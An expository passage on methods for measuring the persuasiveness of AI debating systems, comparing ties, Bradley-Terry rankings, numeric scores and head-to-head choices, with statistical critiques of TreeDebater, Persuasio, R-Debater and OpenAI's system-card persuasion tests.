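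Some ties mean that both texts are bad. *Aya Model* (2024), a project on multilingual language models, gave raters separate "Both good" and "Both bad" answers and told them to use ties "only if you really can't decide". Chatbot Arena also had a "both are bad" button. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used responses from that button to study 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed level in 2024.

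The researchers attribute the rise to voters' higher standards. Votes about which answer was better held steady while votes about whether either was good enough did not, which supports using comparisons for ranking. A researcher who combines both kinds of tie could therefore see the total rise over time even if the systems haven't changed. The votes concern chatbot answers in general, so the effect may be larger or smaller for arguments.

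### When one number per system is not enough

Bradley-Terry and its extensions give each system a single strength, so if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C. This property is called transitivity. Raters' choices can violate it by forming a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

Some cycles arise by chance. If three systems are equally persuasive and each comparison is in effect a coin toss, a cycle will appear a quarter of the time. Collecting more judgments should make these cycles disappear.

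Other cycles persist because raters value different things, even when each rater is consistent. In this invented example, one rater cares most about evidence, another about emotion and a third about clarity.

| Rater | Most persuasive | Middle | Least persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A | B | C |
| Emotion | B | C | A |
| Clarity | C | A | B |

Suppose that, among three raters, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Bradley-Terry would give all three systems the same strength and predict a 50% win rate in every pair, although the winner of each pair actually gets 67% of the votes. Adding more raters with the same three tastes would not remove the cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which studies choices made by language models, not people, handles such cycles by estimating several rankings instead of one.

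A cycle can also arise because a system's persuasiveness depends on its opponent. A system that is good at exposing false statistics will do well against an opponent that quotes many numbers, but may have few rebuttals to one that relies on moral principles. Researchers can look for such effects by comparing the win rate the model predicts for each pair of systems with the win rate in the raters' judgments.

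Habernal and Gurevych ran the most detailed test of whether arguments can be put in order. They took 32 sets of comments and formed every possible pair within each set, an average of 529 pairs per set. They estimated the correct answer for each pair from five raters' votes, then built an order by adding one pair at a time, setting aside any pair that would complete a cycle.

Cycles were closely linked to unreliable judgments. With ties excluded, the researchers could add an average of 199 pairs before the first cycle appeared when they started with the most reliable judgments, but only 37 when they started with the least reliable. This suggests that many cycles came from rater error or very close pairs rather than stable circular preferences.

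Including ties made the problem worse because the method treats tied comments as equals. If A ties with B and B ties with C, a single judgment that A beats C breaks the order. Working from the most reliable judgments down, the researchers had to set aside about 26% of pairs when they included ties and about 9% when they did not. They concluded, as a working hypothesis, that convincingness has the properties of a strict order, with every comment above or below every other, as long as ties are not allowed. The order has no cycles partly because they removed the pairs that caused them.

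Toledo and colleagues later found that 96.2% of 892 groups of three arguments were transitive, compared with the 75% that coin tosses would produce. That rate is probably higher than it would be for arguments in general, because they chose pairs with clearly different individual scores. Both studies ranked single arguments written by people, whereas a debating system produces many speeches in response to many opponents. Comparisons between systems could therefore form cycles even if the speeches on any one motion can be ranked consistently.

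### Twenty-two debaters in one ranking

Robinson and colleagues used Bradley-Terry to rank 22 debaters on their platform, Persuasio. Thirteen were computer science undergraduates. The other nine were three versions each of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, language models from 2024 and 2025. One version was basic, one used several specialised components to draft and select replies, and one could also look up political arguments in a database. All 192 debates were about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare in the United Kingdom.

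With 22 debaters there are 231 possible pairings. The team drew six pairs of excerpts for each pairing, or 1,386 in total, normally with Speaker A on the left in three and on the right in three. Seven raters judged each pair of excerpts, which produced 9,702 judgments. Each debater appeared in 882 of them. The 3,234 raters lived in the UK, and each made three judgments.

The model versions took the top nine places, led by GPT-4o with the extra components and database. The scale sets the strongest debater at 1 and the weakest at 0. The lowest-ranked model version, basic Grok 3, scored 0.74, and the best human scored 0.65. These scores show the debaters' order and relative spacing, but a reader can't convert them into win rates without the original strengths.

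The ranking can be reliable despite the low agreement between individual raters. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one debater to another. Two raters picked at random will agree only 52% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance, but the preference will be clear after several hundred judgments.

The team also produced a separate ranking for each group of raters and compared it with the overall ranking. Agreement, measured with a version of alpha for rankings, was 0.99 for left-leaning raters, 0.92 for right-leaning raters, 0.98 for men and 0.99 for women. The lowest figure was 0.78, for raters over 70, but there were only 58 of them.

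These figures overstate how independent the groups' rankings are, because each group's judgments also count towards the overall ranking; women, for example, supplied 58% of all judgments. The wide gap between models and humans also raises the figures. If two groups agreed only that every model beat every human, and ordered the debaters randomly within those two blocks, their rankings would still have an average correlation of about 0.73. The main groups agreed much more closely than that, so they probably also had similar views of the order within each block. The over-70s' result is only slightly above 0.73.

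Robinson and colleagues call the study exploratory and report no significance tests or confidence intervals. If all 22 debaters were equally persuasive, the nine model versions would fill the top nine places by chance about once in 500,000 rankings. The versions are not independent, because they share three underlying models, but even three models would rank above all 13 humans by chance only once in 560 rankings. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the division between models and humans, though it could easily explain the order of neighbouring debaters.

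The result applies to these particular humans, who were students arguing for positions the researchers had assigned. Some said they were unfamiliar with the difference between left and right in politics. The contest was closer in Zhang and colleagues' study, where the human debaters had years of training and two days to prepare each motion. Over 30 debates, Agent4Debate averaged 1.78 of the three available points and the humans averaged 1.22.

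### A second ranking from formal rules

Robinson and colleagues also ranked the 22 debaters by who won under Persuasio's formal rules on conceding and withdrawing claims. A human whom raters had placed 15th came first, and GPT-4o with the extra components and database fell from first to 13th. Humans took five of the top ten places in the published table, though Robinson and colleagues count six in the accompanying text. The two rankings put 38% of all pairs of debaters in opposite orders.

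Robinson and colleagues conclude that models are better at sounding persuasive than at arguing. However, each model judged for itself whether it had lost. A model will therefore lose less often if it seldom recognises its own concessions, however poor its arguments are, and will rank lower if it concedes readily. The team chose this method because people also decide for themselves when to give up a position, but they accept that a neutral judge might produce different results.

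The formal ranking is also based on much less evidence. Each student had only about six debates, and many pairs of debaters never met. Mistral Medium did not debate any humans, so its position relative to them depends entirely on how each performed against the other models. With so few results, the formal ranking would probably differ somewhat from the raters' ranking even if both measured the same ability. Without confidence intervals, readers cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the debaters' logic and how much from chance or the models' willingness to concede.

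## What happened when the same AI speeches were both scored and compared?

In their study of TreeDebater, Wang and colleagues had the same raters score and compare the same speeches, which allows a direct check on whether the two formats agree. TreeDebater maps out likely attacks and replies before a debate and tracks each side's claims during it. Its opponent, Agent4Debate, divides the work among four components that search, analyse, write and review. Both systems ran on Gemini-2.0-flash and DeepSeek-V3, language models from around the end of 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced them, so the study is now more useful for testing the measurements than the systems.

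### One speech at a time

In the first, single-speech experiment, both systems continued the same debate with a new speech. Each rater scored both versions of the speech and chose the better one. The researchers assigned the systems' sides at random and played the two versions in random order.

Two expert debaters rated how polarising each of 52 motions was, and the team kept the 13 least divisive, including a tax on fatty food and whether couples should split the cost of dates equally. Raters were therefore likely to have weaker prior opinions on these motions than on abortion or immigration.

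The table gives the average scores and TreeDebater's win-tie-lose record for each type of speech.

| Model | Speech | TreeDebater | Agent4Debate | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Pro opening | 3.73 | 3.64 | 5:3:3 |
| Gemini | Con opening | 3.91 | 3.64 | 6:1:4 |
| Gemini | Pro rebuttal | 4.06 | 3.94 | 2:6:1 |
| Gemini | Con rebuttal | 3.25 | 3.65 | 2:3:5 |
| Gemini | Pro closing | 3.91 | 3.64 | 7:1:3 |
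| Gemini | Con closing | 3.25 | 2.75 | 5:2:1 |
| **Gemini** | **All** | **3.69** | **3.54** | **27:16:17** |
| DeepSeek | Pro opening | 4.27 | 3.45 | 8:2:1 |
| DeepSeek | Con opening | 3.36 | 3.18 | 4:4:3 |
| DeepSeek | Pro rebuttal | 4.18 | 3.73 | 8:1:2 |
| DeepSeek | Con rebuttal | 3.73 | 3.55 | 4:4:3 |
| DeepSeek | Pro closing | 4.27 | 3.45 | 3:5:3 |
| DeepSeek | Con closing | 4.27 | 3.45 | 6:4:1 |
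| **DeepSeek** | **All** | **4.01** | **3.47** | **33:20:13** |

TreeDebater had the higher score in 11 of the 12 rows, as Wang and colleagues report. They say the same of its win rate, but in the comparison records it is ahead in ten rows, tied in one and behind in one. They also report 66 comparisons for each model, but the Gemini records add up to 60, and they do not explain the difference.

Sixty comparisons between two systems are enough to detect only a large difference. That is still more than the 42 judgments Robinson and colleagues collected for each pair of debaters, although their ranking also draws on how each debater did against the other 20.

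### Could the results be chance?

A sign test drops the ties from a win-tie-lose record and calculates how often a record at least as lopsided, in either direction, would occur if every remaining comparison were a coin toss. This probability is called a p-value, and researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence that the result isn't due to chance alone.

With Gemini, TreeDebater won 27 of the 44 comparisons that had a winner. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 17% of the time (p = 0.17), so this is weak evidence that raters preferred either system. With DeepSeek, TreeDebater won 33 of 46 (p ≈ 0.005).

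Even the DeepSeek result is less secure than it looks, because a sign test assumes that the comparisons are independent. The team sampled ten combinations of motion and sides for each stage but collected 22 comparisons per stage with DeepSeek, so at least some raters must have judged speeches from the same debate. One very good rebuttal by TreeDebater could therefore have produced several wins. If, as a bad case, the comparisons came in pairs that always had the same result, the 46 comparisons would count as only 23 independent ones, and p would rise to between 0.03 and 0.09.

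Wang and colleagues published no significance tests but did publish standard deviations, which measure how widely the scores spread around their average. Readers can use these to roughly check the scores too.

### Were the choices clearer than the scores?

Wang and colleagues write that the win rates show "a clearer win" than the scores, and suggest that the score gap was small because raters tended to give 3s and 4s. With Gemini, the gap is 0.15 points on a scale that spans four points, while raters preferred TreeDebater about 1.6 times as often as its opponent. With DeepSeek, the gap is 0.54 points, and raters preferred TreeDebater about 2.5 times as often.

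A ratio of 2.5 can't be compared directly with a gap of half a point, even though it sounds more impressive, because the two numbers are in different units. Even within one format, the choice of unit affects how large a result looks. On their project page, Wang and colleagues present the DeepSeek gap, from 3.47 to 4.01, as a 15.6% improvement. If the same five labels had run from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, the same ratings would have averaged 2.47 and 3.01, a 22% improvement. Their abstract in the 2026 conference proceedings leads with the 15.6% figure and omits the win-tie-lose record.

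It is fairer to compare how easily chance could explain each result. The values below for the scores are rough because they come from the published averages and standard deviations and treat each rater's two scores as unrelated. If raters who liked one version tended to like the other, the evidence from the scores would be stronger than these values show.

| Speeches | p-value from scores | p-value from choices |
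|---|---|---|
| Gemini, all | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek, all | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| DeepSeek, without closings | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The head-to-head choices give somewhat stronger evidence with Gemini, while the scores give somewhat stronger evidence with DeepSeek. The last row excludes the DeepSeek closing scores, which may contain an error, and there the choices again give stronger evidence. None of these differences is large enough to establish that one format detects more than the other.

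Raters scored the two versions side by side and probably compared them while scoring, so the study also does not test absolute scoring alone. If each rater had heard only one version, the gap might have been smaller or absent.

### Where the two measures disagree

One rater gave both systems' opening speeches a 3 but still preferred TreeDebater's. This is the simplest way for the two formats to give different results. The rater notices a difference, but it's too small to change either speech's score.

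The largest disagreement in the table is harder to explain. For DeepSeek's Pro closings, TreeDebater averages 4.27 and Agent4Debate 3.45, yet each won three comparisons and five were ties. Over the 11 comparisons, TreeDebater scored nine more points in total, 47 against 38. If raters gave tied speeches equal scores and scored the loser at least one point below the winner, TreeDebater's three losses would have put it at least three points behind. It would then have needed to gain at least 12 points from its three wins, which is only possible if all three raters gave TreeDebater a 5 and Agent4Debate a 1.

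This is very unlikely. Some raters may have given scores that conflicted with their choices, for instance by scoring TreeDebater a point higher and then calling the speeches equal. Or the published numbers may contain a mistake.

There is some evidence of a mistake in the published scores for DeepSeek's closings. The same two averages, 4.27 and 3.45, appear in three rows of the DeepSeek results, although the records beside them differ (8:2:1, 3:5:3 and 6:4:1). The standard deviations for the closings also don't fit these averages. If 11 whole-number scores average 4.27, their standard deviation can be 0.47 or 0.65 but nothing in between, and the published figure for TreeDebater's Con closings is 0.50. The other three standard deviations for closings don't fit exactly either, while all eight for DeepSeek's openings and rebuttals do. Either the averages or the standard deviations could be wrong,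 so the Pro closings are poor evidence that scores and choices measure different things.

The main result holds if we leave out the closings, though TreeDebater's lead with DeepSeek falls from 0.54 points to 0.41. Its record is then 24:11:9.

Elsewhere, the scores and head-to-head comparisons mostly agree. DeepSeek's Con openings and Con rebuttals each have a score gap of 0.18 points and a head-to-head record of 4:4:3. Agent4Debate has the higher score only for Gemini's Con rebuttals, where it also has the better record.

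### Speeches that raters never heard in full

The debates had strict time limits, which the researchers enforced by cutting the audio after the last full sentence that fitted. TreeDebater estimates the spoken length of each speech and revises it until it fits, so it always met the limit. Agent4Debate had only a rough word budget, and 13.5% of its closing statements fitted within two minutes with Gemini and 5.8% with DeepSeek.

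Raters therefore heard most of Agent4Debate's closings without their endings. One rater complained that a closing from Agent4Debate did not "feel really closing to me" and seemed to belong in the rebuttal. The cut may be why, though the study does not report whether this speech was cut short.

The closing results reflect which system can keep to two minutes as well as which makes better arguments, although it is reasonable to penalise a debater for running over time.

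Another exclusion favoured Agent4Debate. With Gemini, 23% of its debates contained a badly formed speech, often because it had delivered its internal reviewer's feedback as the speech. The researchers removed these debates before any rater heard them, so the Gemini results compare TreeDebater with Agent4Debate only when Agent4Debate worked properly.

### Whole debates

The second experiment used full debates with side swaps. Three raters per debate scored every stage and reported their attitude to the motion before and after the debate.

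The published opinion shift figure is the share of votes that moved towards a system's side. Votes that did not move count for neither side, so the two shares in each row below add up to less than 1.

| Model | System | Opening | Rebuttal | Closing | Opinion shift wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | TreeDebater | 3.60 | 3.58 | 3.54 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | Agent4Debate | 2.96 | 2.92 | 2.98 | 0.13 |
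| DeepSeek | TreeDebater | 3.87 | 3.71 | 3.38 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek | Agent4Debate | 3.73 | 3.81 | 3.57 | 0.30 |

With Gemini, TreeDebater did better on both measures. With DeepSeek, Agent4Debate scored higher in the rebuttal and the closing, and slightly higher on average (3.70 against 3.65), but more votes moved towards TreeDebater.

Wang and colleagues describe the opinion shift results as 3.5 times and 1.3 times as many wins as Agent4Debate. The numbers of votes behind these ratios are small. Four motions, two debates each and three raters make 24 votes for Gemini, and the published shares match 11 votes for TreeDebater and 3 for Agent4Debate. A sign test gives p of about 0.06. For DeepSeek, seven motions should produce 42 votes, so the lead of 0.10 amounts to about four people, and p is about 0.6. (The appendix instead gives 36 whole-debate ratings for each model, which matches neither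 number.)

These tests make significance too easy to reach, because they treat the judgments of three people who hear the same debate as independent. If we count motions instead of people, the Gemini experiment could not have produced a convincing result, because even a system that won on all four motions would have p = 0.125.

The DeepSeek scores are no more decisive than the votes. The standard deviations for whole debates run from 0.15 to 0.35, much smaller than those for individual ratings in the first experiment, so they probably describe how a system's average varied from motion to motion. If so, the three gaps between the systems with DeepSeek are each at most about 1.5 times their standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), while the gaps with Gemini are around three times theirs. The simplest explanation is that neither the scores nor the votes showed a clear difference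 between the two systems in the DeepSeek debates, and the two measures leaned in opposite directions by chance.

When raters compared single speeches, TreeDebater had a clear lead with DeepSeek, but the lead disappeared in whole debates between the same two systems. It is not obvious why. A shortage of ratings does not explain it, since each system received about 42 scores per stage in the whole debates and only 22 in the first experiment.

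### Did raters fall back on their own opinions?

Wang and colleagues think the lead disappeared because both systems argued reasonably well. They suggest that listeners then give more weight to their own beliefs about the motion than to how well each side debates. Their evidence is that on four of the seven DeepSeek motions, the same side won both debates whichever system argued it. Con won both on three of those motions and Pro on one.

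To see how strong this evidence is, consider what each explanation predicts:

- If the better system always won, the winning side would change with every side swap, and no motion would have the same side winning twice.
- If the side always decided the result, the same side would win twice on all seven motions.
- If each debate were a coin toss, the same side would win twice on half of the motions, or about 3.5 out of seven.

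There were four double wins. That rules out the idea that TreeDebater consistently beat Agent4Debate, but it is almost exactly what coin tosses would produce. If some debates were tied, chance would produce fewer double wins, so four would be slightly more surprising.

Even if one side had a real advantage, it might not come from raters' opinions, because some motions are easier to argue from one side. A listener with no view on a fat tax could find the case against it stronger both times because that side has better arguments.

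The explanation also fits the scores better than the opinion shifts. A rater guided by prior belief might well give higher scores to the side they already support. But a rater who keeps that belief will vote the same way before and after the debate, so their vote won't count as an opinion shift. Wang and colleagues do not specify which measure they used to decide who "wins" these debates.

A better test would check whether raters who favoured a motion before the debate gave Pro higher scores than raters who opposed it. The team had the data for this, because each rater stated an attitude beforehand, but the study does not report the analysis.

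If Con has an advantage on some motion, swapping sides gives each system that advantage once, so the average is fair to both. But the advantage still adds noise, which can hide a modest difference in skill when only three people hear each debate. The first experiment avoided this because both versions of a speech argued for the same side, which is why Wang and colleagues recommend that design for comparing debating skill.

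### Did a weak opening make raters harsher?

The team's other explanation is that Agent4Debate's poor early speeches made raters more critical of it later. This explanation concerns the Gemini debates, where TreeDebater led by about 0.6 points at every stage.

The first experiment offers some support, because Agent4Debate's rebuttals with Gemini scored slightly higher there than TreeDebater's, averaging 3.80 against 3.66. In whole debates, Agent4Debate scored 0.66 points lower than TreeDebater. Something about hearing the whole debate, or about these particular debates, put it at a disadvantage.

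TreeDebater led by 0.64 points in the opening, 0.66 in the rebuttal and 0.56 in the closing, but its lead should have grown if raters had become steadily harsher on Agent4Debate. Agent4Debate's openings also scored 0.68 points lower in whole debates than in the first experiment. Raters had not had a chance to form a bad impression of it by the opening, so the drop must have another cause, such as the four motions drawn, the raters who took part, or having TreeDebater as an opponent. The same cause could have lowered the later scores.

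An early impression could still have kept the deficit from shrinking. Researchers could test this by playing the same rebuttal to two groups of raters, one after a strong opening and the other after a weak one. The rebuttal would have to make sense after both.

### Choosing one speech out of four

Li, Wang and colleagues also combined scores with a choice in *R-Debater* (2026, first released in December 2025). Their system, R-Debater, looks up arguments from past debates and adapts them. They gave it an unfinished debate from a Chinese university competition and had it write the next speech. Three other systems did the same: Agent4Debate, a language model with no help, and a language model whose only help was retrieved material added to its instructions.

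Twenty members of a university debating society scored all four speeches from 1 to 10 on six qualities: emotional appeal, clarity, arrangement, relevance, factual accuracy and logic. They then chose the speech they preferred overall.

| System | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| R-Debater | 76.32% |
| Agent4Debate | 15.79% |
| Language model alone | 7.89% |
| Language model with retrieved material | 0% |

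Li and colleagues do not report the number of choices, but these percentages match 29, 6, 3 and 0 out of 38, or about two choices per rater. If raters had picked at random, each system would have received nine or ten choices on average, so chance is unlikely to explain R-Debater's lead, even allowing for some choices sharing a rater or a debate.

In their introduction, Li and colleagues write that experts preferred R-Debater in over 75% of "pairwise comparisons", but the raters actually chose one speech from four. A system picked at random would win 50% of the time between two speeches but only 25% among four, so 76% is more impressive here than it would be head to head. R-Debater was ahead of Agent4Debate in the 29 cases where raters chose R-Debater and behind in the six where they chose Agent4Debate. The order of the two is unknown in the other three cases, so R-Debater beat Agent4Debate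 in between 76% and 84% of cases.

A single choice also doesn't show how a rater would rank the other speeches. The language model with retrieved material got no votes, but it might have been every rater's second choice. The six scores could settle this, but Li and colleagues published them only as a chart, so readers can't check precisely how far the scores and the choices agree.

The sample form that raters received suggests one reason the choice may have been easy. In a debate about whether globalisation has sped up since the pandemic, the next speech has to answer an opponent who has just argued that it is slowing down. Three of the four candidate speeches mostly repeat their side's original case, and only one directly answers the opponent's points. Experienced debaters would notice this at once, and a large preference for that speech might reflect its fit to the task more than its persuasiveness.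 The form does not show which system wrote that speech.

Li and colleagues also had a computer program score speeches written from the same debates. On its scale, where 1 is close to perfect, R-Debater led Agent4Debate by only 0.04 to 0.06, depending on the language model. Human raters chose R-Debater almost five times as often as Agent4Debate. As with TreeDebater, the gap was much larger in choices than in scores, but here a program did the scoring and humans did the comparing, so the change in format may not explain the difference.

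### A larger study with both measures

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) used a similar combination of measures on a larger scale, in 100 debates between Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, and 20 experienced human debaters. Five raters per debate picked a winner, scored the debaters from 0 to 100 on 11 qualities, and stated their own position on the motion before and after the debate.

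The model won 51.2% of the verdicts, which is indistinguishable from an even contest, but ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. These results are compatible because a small advantage may be enough to lift an average debater several places in a closely matched field. The ranking also depends on which qualities are scored. The model generally scored higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, but only equal to them on convincingness, evidence and originality. Good presentation raises an average over all 11 qualities even if it doesn't help to win the debate.

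## Why do scores bunch together when both sides argue well?

Wang and colleagues attributed TreeDebater's small lead in scores to raters giving mostly 3s and 4s. Scores can bunch together like this for at least five reasons. Four of them can hide a real difference between systems, and the fifth is that the systems do not differ.

Close averages don't prove that the ratings themselves have bunched, because an equal mix of 2s and 5s has the same average as an equal mix of 3s and 4s.

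### Five causes

When two good debating systems compete, raters may be able to use only 3, 4 and 5 on a five-point scale, because no competent speech is "Poor" and few are "Weak". A rater who thinks one speech is worth 3.6 and another 4.4 has to give both a 4.

Raters may also avoid the ends of the scale. Someone about to hear several speeches doesn't know how good the best one will be, so they may save the 5 for a better speech and never give it. This habit would appear whatever speeches they heard.

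The rubric can cause bunching even when raters follow it exactly. In TreeDebater's rubric, the description of a 3 fits almost anything a current language model writes, and one impressive point is enough for a 4. Suppose one speech for free buses explains how the city would pay for them and another ignores the cost. If both are fluent and each has one memorable line, both could get a 4, although the first would be much harder to answer in a debate.

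A ceiling is a limit at the top of the scale. A speech that only just deserves a 5 gets the same score as one that is far better. If cautious raters refuse to give 5s, the ceiling drops to 4 in practice, and good systems reach it sooner.

Finally, the speeches may be about equally persuasive, in which case similar scores are correct. TreeDebater and Agent4Debate ran on the same language model in each set of debates, so they could draw on much the same knowledge.

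### Telling the causes apart

Each of the five causes can produce the same cluster of 3s and 4s, so to identify the cause, a researcher usually has to change something in the study and see whether the scores spread out.

| Possible cause | What to change or add | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few usable points | Give a random half of the raters a 0-to-100 scale | The finer scores separate the systems and predict which speech a rater prefers |
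| Avoidance of extremes | Include one terrible speech and one outstanding speech | Some raters still give nothing below 2 or above 4 |
| A rubric with a broad middle | Rewrite the descriptions but keep five points | The same speeches get more varied scores |
| A ceiling | Add two levels above 5 | Many speeches that would have got a 5 get a 6 or 7 |
| No real difference | Ask raters to choose between the speeches | Choices split evenly, but the same raters reject a deliberately weakened speech |

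None of these checks is perfect. Raters with a 0-to-100 scale may use 60, 80 and 100 in place of 3, 4 and 5, and any extra detail may be noise. It therefore matters whether the finer scores predict which speech raters prefer. Careless raters would also split evenly between two speeches, so the weakened speech is included to check whether raters notice a difference in quality.

An even split can also hide strong preferences. If half the raters consistently prefer system A for its evidence and the other half prefer system B for its emotional appeal, the systems tie overall even though raters can easily tell them apart. The researcher can detect this by having each rater judge several pairs.

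At least some raters in Wang and colleagues' study used the top of the scale. TreeDebater's Pro openings with DeepSeek averaged 4.27 over 11 ratings, so at least three of those ratings were 5s. The published averages aren't enough to tell the other causes of bunching apart.

### A small gap and a large ratio from the same ratings

When scores bunch together, a win-tie-lose record can look much more decisive than the scores, even when both contain the same information. In an invented example, system A gets a 4 in 60% of its ratings and system B in 45%, and all their other ratings are 3s. Their means are 3.60 and 3.45.

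Now draw one of A's ratings and one of B's at random, and call the higher one the winner:

- A wins if it has a 4 and B has a 3, which happens in 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of pairs.
- B wins if it has a 4 and A has a 3, which happens in 0.45 × 0.40 = 18% of pairs.
- The remaining 49% are ties.

System A wins 1.8 times as often as it loses, but this ratio comes from the same ratings as its 0.15-point lead, and no rater has compared the two systems. The large win ratio and the small score gap may therefore be the same difference expressed in different units. TreeDebater's Gemini speeches also led by 0.15 points, with a win ratio of 1.6.

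When every rating is either a 3 or a 4, A's share of wins minus its share of losses equals the gap between the means. Here, 33% minus 18% is 15%, or 0.15. But the same gap can produce very different ratios of wins to losses. If A got a 4 in 95% of its ratings and B in 80%, the gap would still be 0.15 points, but A would tie 77% of pairs, win 19% and lose 4%, a win-to-loss ratio of almost 5 to 1.

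Compression shrinks the spread of the scores as well as the gap between systems. In the original example, each system's scores have a standard deviation of about 0.5, and the gap is about 0.3 standard deviations. If the scores were spread twice as widely, a gap of 0.3 points would also be about 0.3 standard deviations, so it would be no more impressive. A narrow range of scores therefore doesn't by itself make a comparison weak, though researchers do lose information when a rater sees a difference between two speeches but has to give them the same score.

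### What a direct choice can add

Raters can notice differences smaller than one step on the scale. For example, one rater gave both systems' openings a 3 but preferred TreeDebater's. In the example above, 49 of every 100 random pairs are ties. Suppose raters compare the speeches directly and pick a winner in 24 of those 49, while the other results stay the same.

If the raters choose A 15 times and B 9 times, A's record becomes 48 wins, 25 ties and 27 losses. Its lead over B has grown from 15 wins to 21, so the choices have added evidence. But if the raters are guessing, they will choose each system about 12 times, and A's record will be 45 wins, 25 ties and 30 losses. Its lead is still 15, and its ratio of wins to losses has fallen from 1.8 to 1.5.

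To find out which has happened, a researcher can look at the pairs of speeches that a rater scored equally. If raters choose the same system's speech in well over half of these pairs, and there are enough pairs to rule out chance, their choices contain information that their scores lack. Wang and colleagues' raters scored and compared each pair of speeches, so the data would allow this check.

Direct comparison also cancels out differences in how strictly raters score. In the earlier example, the strict and lenient raters both preferred system A, so A wins every time if each rater compares the systems directly. If a researcher instead pairs their scores at random, A loses whenever the strict rater's 3 for A is paired with the lenient rater's 4 for B, which happens a quarter of the time.

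Differences between topics cancel in the same way. Raters may give high scores to any speech about free buses and low scores to any about a complicated tax, but this can't favour either system if both speeches in a pair are on the same topic.

Scores have the same advantage when each rater scores both systems on the same motion, so comparing matched choices with unmatched scores makes the choice format look better than it is.

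### OpenAI's two human tests

OpenAI tested several of its models in both formats in late 2024 and early 2025. It has since replaced all of those models, so the results are now useful mainly for what they show about measurement.

OpenAI (2024) described both tests in the system card, or safety report, for its model o1. The first used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with 4 million members. People post an opinion there, such as that guests should take their shoes off by default, and others try to change their mind. If a reply succeeds, the poster awards it a "delta".

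OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies from the forum and had its models write replies too. Raters saw a post with either a human's or a model's reply and used a rubric to score the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5. The raters had not written the posts, so the test measured how persuasive they found the replies rather than whether the replies changed the posters' minds, which the forum does record.

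OpenAI used 3,000 ratings to estimate how likely a model's reply was to be rated higher than a human's. The estimate was roughly 80% to 90% for all four models (GPT-4o, o1, o1-preview and o1-mini). OpenAI (2025) reported the same range for GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini in the o3-mini card the following month.

In the second test, a head-to-head comparison, raters read short political messages from two models and chose the more persuasive one, as if they were reading both on social media. OpenAI asked the models to use strategies including sarcasm, disparagement and logical reasoning. Within each pair, both models received the same instructions and supported the same side.

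In the December card, o1 won 47.1% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. In the January card it won 53.3%, reversing their order. OpenAI says in the January card that it used the latest versions of models already in public use, so GPT-4o may have changed between the tests. The o1 versions may also have differed. For the December test, OpenAI used a version without the final safety measures because the released version refused to write political persuasion. OpenAI does not specify the o1 version in the January card.

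Chance could also explain these results. The text of the cards doesn't include the number of comparisons or a margin of error. With fewer than about 900 independent comparisons, neither result would be distinguishable from an even split.

The scores put both models in the same wide range, while the head-to-head choices ranked them in two different orders. Neither result establishes that one model was more persuasive. The difference between the results can't be attributed entirely to the formats, because one test used replies to Reddit posts and the other used political messages.

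### The chance of beating a human text

The chance that a randomly chosen rating for one source is higher than a randomly chosen rating for another is called the probability of superiority. The calculation is the same as for systems A and B above. For a model and a group of human texts on a five-point scale, it is:

P(model beats human) = m₁h₁ + m₂h₂ + m₃h₃ + m₄h₄ + m₅h₅

For example, m₄ is the share of the model's ratings that are 4s, and h₄ is the share of human ratings below 4. The calculation uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't assume equal steps between them. Researchers must still decide how to count ties, and OpenAI does not state how it counted them.

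In the invented example below, 10% of the ratings for human texts are 1s, 25% are 2s, 30% are 3s, 25% are 4s and 10% are 5s. Texts by models C, D and E get only 4s and 5s.

| | Model C | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of 4 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Ratings of 5 | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Mean score | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Outright wins against human texts | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Ties | 19% | 16% | 10% |
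| Wins with ties as half-wins | 84.5% | 88% | 95% |

Model E gets the highest possible score, a 5, every time but wins only 90% of pairs outright, because a tenth of the human texts also got a 5. Counting ties as half-wins raises the maximum possible win rate to 95%.

This matters because OpenAI treated results above the 95th percentile as clear superhuman performance. In this example, no model could pass that mark under either rule. A model could pass it only if fewer than 5% of human texts got a 5 when only outright wins count, or fewer than 10% when ties count as half-wins. The cards don't show how the human ratings were distributed, so readers can't tell whether the scale would have allowed a superhuman result. Averaging several ratings of each text would produce scores such as 4.7 and fewer ties at the top, but the cards don't mention averaging.

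The conversion can also hide differences between models. If ties count as half-wins, C and D would both fall in OpenAI's range of 80% to 90%. But if we draw one rating at random from each model and compare the two, D's is higher in 36% of pairs and lower in 16%.

The test could separate weak models from strong ones. Ars Technica reported in *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* that the 2022 version of ChatGPT reached the 38th percentile, o1-mini the 77th at its release, and o1 the high 80s. The scores therefore bunched mainly among the newer models, which could mean that those models were near a ceiling or were similarly persuasive.

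The percentages also depend on which human replies the models had to beat. OpenAI calls these replies "persuasive" but does not specify whether each had earned a delta. Its summary adds to the uncertainty by describing o1's arguments as "similarly persuasive to human-written text", an odd description of a model that beats human replies at least 80% of the time.

### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI removed both tests from its system cards within months. The *Deep research System Card*, from February 2025, kept the ChangeMyView test but dropped the side-by-side comparison. Every model again scored 80% to 90%. The *GPT-4.5 System Card*, published two days later, had no human-rated persuasion test. Its only persuasion tests were two games between AI models, in which one tried to get the other to hand over money or say a secret word.

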